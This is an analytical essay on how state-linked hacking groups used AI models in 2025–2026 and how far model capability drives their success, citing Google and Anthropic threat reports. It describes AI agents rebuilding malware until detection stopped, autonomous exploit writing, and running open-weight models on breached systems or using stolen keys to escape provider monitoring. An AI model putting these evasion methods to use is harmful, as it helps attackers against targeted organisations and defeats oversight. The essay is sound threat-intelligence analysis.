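During 2026, Google's analysts saw attackers move from using AI as an assistant to using it to run parts of an attack. In February, Google reported that groups were using AI to speed up phishing and research on targets, and were beginning to show interest in AI agents. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google's analysts thought the advanced groups they track had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift". By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as using generative models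 on an industrial scale.

In September, Google said that an espionage group linked to China had tried to use the company's Gemini model to design an automated system for exploring a target's network and deciding what to do there, according to SecurityBrief US. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November, suspected Chinese espionage groups were experimenting with open-source attack frameworks, and that one group linked to China was building its own.

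Google's analysts think these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces that make them easier to catch. This is a serious drawback for spies who want to stay in a network for months. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, against organisations in government, defence, finance and other sectors since at least August. The warning is good evidence that these tools are used on real networks, but the attackers may be criminals rather than state hackers.

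Google also found what it called its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws without a human in the loop. A program on an exposed server compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The operator's notes were in Russian and the targets seemed to be French media, entertainment and education websites, but neither fact shows that a state was behind the operation.

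Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a state operation, covering activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

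The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Responding to each new detection therefore took the attackers much less effort than if a programmer had needed to rewrite the code. In July, Microsoft had published a report on one of the group's methods, which used hotel wifi to reach guests' devices, so part of Anthropic's account has independent support.

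CAISI's chart has no line for Russia, so a ranking based on it would leave out the state behind the most detailed recent case. The Russian group used an American company's model, as GTG-1002 had. The hacking operations that Anthropic found in this period used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those two, but attackers also had less opportunity to use them, since Fable 5 came out only in June and Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

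Another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. The group's operators spoke Chinese and were probably based in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They used Claude around the clock to search network equipment and security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators targeted about 50 organisations and collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not claim that the state directed it. One member was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, so the group may have been building skills to sell.

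States also use AI to write malware. The security news outlet Risky Business describes a report by the security company Bitdefender on SilkParasite, an espionage group that attacked governments in Central Asia. The group had seven families of malware for controlling victims' computers, five of them previously undocumented. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is linked to China. If AI makes it easy to write new malware for each operation, investigators will find it harder to connect operations to one another and to a government.

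### What providers and investigators cannot see

An AI company can report only on its own users. Anthropic, for example, has no record of attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Discussing Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Known cases are therefore not a fair sample of state operations and may leave out the most careful groups.

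An invented example shows how misleading reported cases could be. Suppose that 20 state groups use AI for hacking, 16 through one American provider and four on their own machines. If the provider catches half of the groups using its service, it reports eight cases. If ten of the 16 switch to their own machines the next year, the provider has six left and reports three. Reported cases fall by more than half, although the same 20 groups are still hacking. In both years, every reported case involves an American model.

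At least one group linked to China seems to have made this switch for part of its work. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, Google suspects an espionage group called UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already breached. The model ran on the victims' computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that running it there also kept the group's prompts away from commercial services' monitoring.

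Investigators could find this model because it was on the victims' systems. If UNC6508 had run it on its own servers, investigators might have noticed that the intruder worked unusually fast, but they could not have examined the model. For a state with its own chips, running models on its own servers is probably both the best-hidden option and the most convenient.

If Chinese hackers chose Claude in 2025 because Chinese models were weaker, they would be expected to switch to Chinese models as those improved. UNC6508's use of an open-weight model is only weak evidence of such a switch, because open-weight models can come from any country and the group had other reasons to avoid a commercial service. GTG-10007, by contrast, used Claude during the period covered by Anthropic's 2026 report. There are too few cases to tell whether Chinese groups in general have switched.

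A provider can be wrong about who is using its model, even when it checks its own records. Anthropic found criminals and a hacktivist running attacks through stolen access keys, so their activity looked like the key owners'. A state could do the same. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. Anthropic says one of the affected users probably had ties to the Chinese military. If the accusation is true, that user appeared to be using a Chinese model but was using an American one, perhaps without knowing it.

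Threat reports also contain very little about American operations. AI companies write them to expose misuse, and an American agency that uses a model under contract is a legitimate customer. The reports therefore cannot be used to compare China with the United States. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so its Chinese and Russian cases do not reliably show what is typical.

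### What an operation needs besides a model

An agency needs operators who can direct the model and check its results. It also needs infrastructure, such as servers and internet domains, that victims cannot easily trace to the agency, and it needs to know which organisations and people have the information it wants. Running many agents at once takes computing power, and someone with authority has to approve the operation.

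There is a good argument that these things matter more than the model. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that state hackers had the upper hand long before they used AI. For example, UNC6508 stole data from research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025 and went undetected for more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. The article mentions no use of AI, and when the campaign began, no model could attack a whole network by itself.

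The hacking group UNC6508 set up victims' email systems to forward any message that contained one of nearly 150 search terms, including particular people's phone numbers and email addresses and phrases about military strategy and technology. Hacking tests give the model its target, so they do not measure the knowledge needed to choose such terms.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that a state's other resources now matter less. In its 2026 report, it claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone and used stolen keys to access AI without paying. This person targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

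The hacktivist broke into one target in three, a better rate than GTG-1002 achieved against about 30 organisations. But small political websites are probably much easier to break into than large technology companies and government agencies, and the hacktivist may also have had a newer model. Still, one person could hardly have attacked so many organisations a few years ago, let alone built a search engine for the stolen data.

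AI agents can replace some of a state's resources more easily than others. They can do much of the operators' work. GTG-20006, for example, had them register domains and set up servers for phishing. Attackers can also steal computing power. Help Net Security reports that thieves ran up bills of more than $100,000 in a day on some victims' AI accounts. A state could do this too, but it would risk exposing an operation to save a fairly small sum.

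Choosing targets is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic found that people still made the decisions they cared about most, including whom to attack. AI did help with intelligence work: Claude sorted the data that GTG-1002 had stolen by likely intelligence value, and GTG-10007 had 13 AI agents collecting public documents on a schedule.

The work that staff must still do themselves limits the value of a better hacking model. In a hypothetical operation, staff spend 200 hours hacking and 40 hours choosing the target and studying what was stolen. A model that does 90% of the hacking reduces their work from 240 hours to 60, so they can run four times as many operations. A perfect hacking model would reduce it to 40 hours and allow six times as many. The agency could also reach six times as many with the imperfect model by halving the time staff spend on targets and stolen material. Whenever a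 model already does most of the hacking, a higher score on hacking tests adds less and the remaining human work matters more.

A state's hacking operations depend partly on what its government permits, which is separate from its model's ability. The government may decide that an intrusion isn't worth the risk of retaliation, or prefer to save an exploit for a more important target. Two states with the same model and equally good staff could therefore behave very differently, and one that carries out few operations may be restrained rather than weak.

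AI has made it much easier to attack many weakly protected organisations, and a state's experienced staff now give it less of an advantage in such attacks. But there is little evidence that an individual with an AI model can match a state at long, quiet espionage against a chosen target. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported.

### Whether results follow model scores

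No published case appears to show a state's results rising or falling with the scores of its models. To show this, investigators would need to observe one group attacking similar targets with models of different known ability. The cases with the best evidence do not allow that comparison:

| Case | Suspected link | Model | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508, 2023–2025 | China | no AI use reported | more than a year of undetected theft |
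| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chinese state | Claude, version not given | a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| GTG-20006, reported in 2026 | Russian state | Claude, below Fable and Mythos | more than 20 targets, mail taken from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007, reported in 2026 | Chinese-speaking, state role unclear | Claude, below Fable and Mythos | about 50 targets, possible unknown flaws |

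The oldest campaign is among the most successful, although it apparently used no AI. This does not show that AI is useless to spies, because the groups had different aims and investigators learned about them in different ways. For example, Anthropic caught GTG-1002 while it was still active, whereas UNC6508 collected data for more than a year before anyone noticed.

UNC6508 comes closest to a before-and-after case because investigators have linked the group to both the earlier campaign and the open-weight model. A useful comparison would require knowing how much the group stole with the model's help and how much it could have stolen without it.

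The one claim that a Chinese model increased the amount of hacking comes from OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news story. It reports that hackers more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. However, it counts independent hackers together with state-linked ones and also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so it cannot isolate DeepSeek's effect. An increase in attacks also does not show how many succeeded. The summary is too weak a source to support a conclusion about China's capability.

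Statistics for all attackers are consistent with better models leading to more hacking. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Model scores rose sharply between those periods. But Google's figure does not separate states from criminals, and part of the increase could be due to defenders getting better at noticing attacks. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, cannot explain much of the August figure because Z.ai released its weights only around the end of the month.

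John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, goes further than these figures and says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers' operations have benefited from AI. That is plausible, and GTG-20006's automatic repair of its malware is a clear example. But it is unclear whether a model that scores 60% on ExploitBench would help a state much more than one that scores 40%. In the operations that Anthropic described in 2026, attackers mainly relied on familiar methods such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, and the weaker model might be good enough for these.

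AI companies could provide better evidence. Anthropic presumably knows which model each banned account used, and for some groups it knows how many organisations they targeted and breached. If it published these figures by model, outsiders could check whether attackers with higher-scoring models broke into a larger share of similar targets. More skilled attackers might choose better models, so the most informative comparison would be of the same group before and after it changed models.
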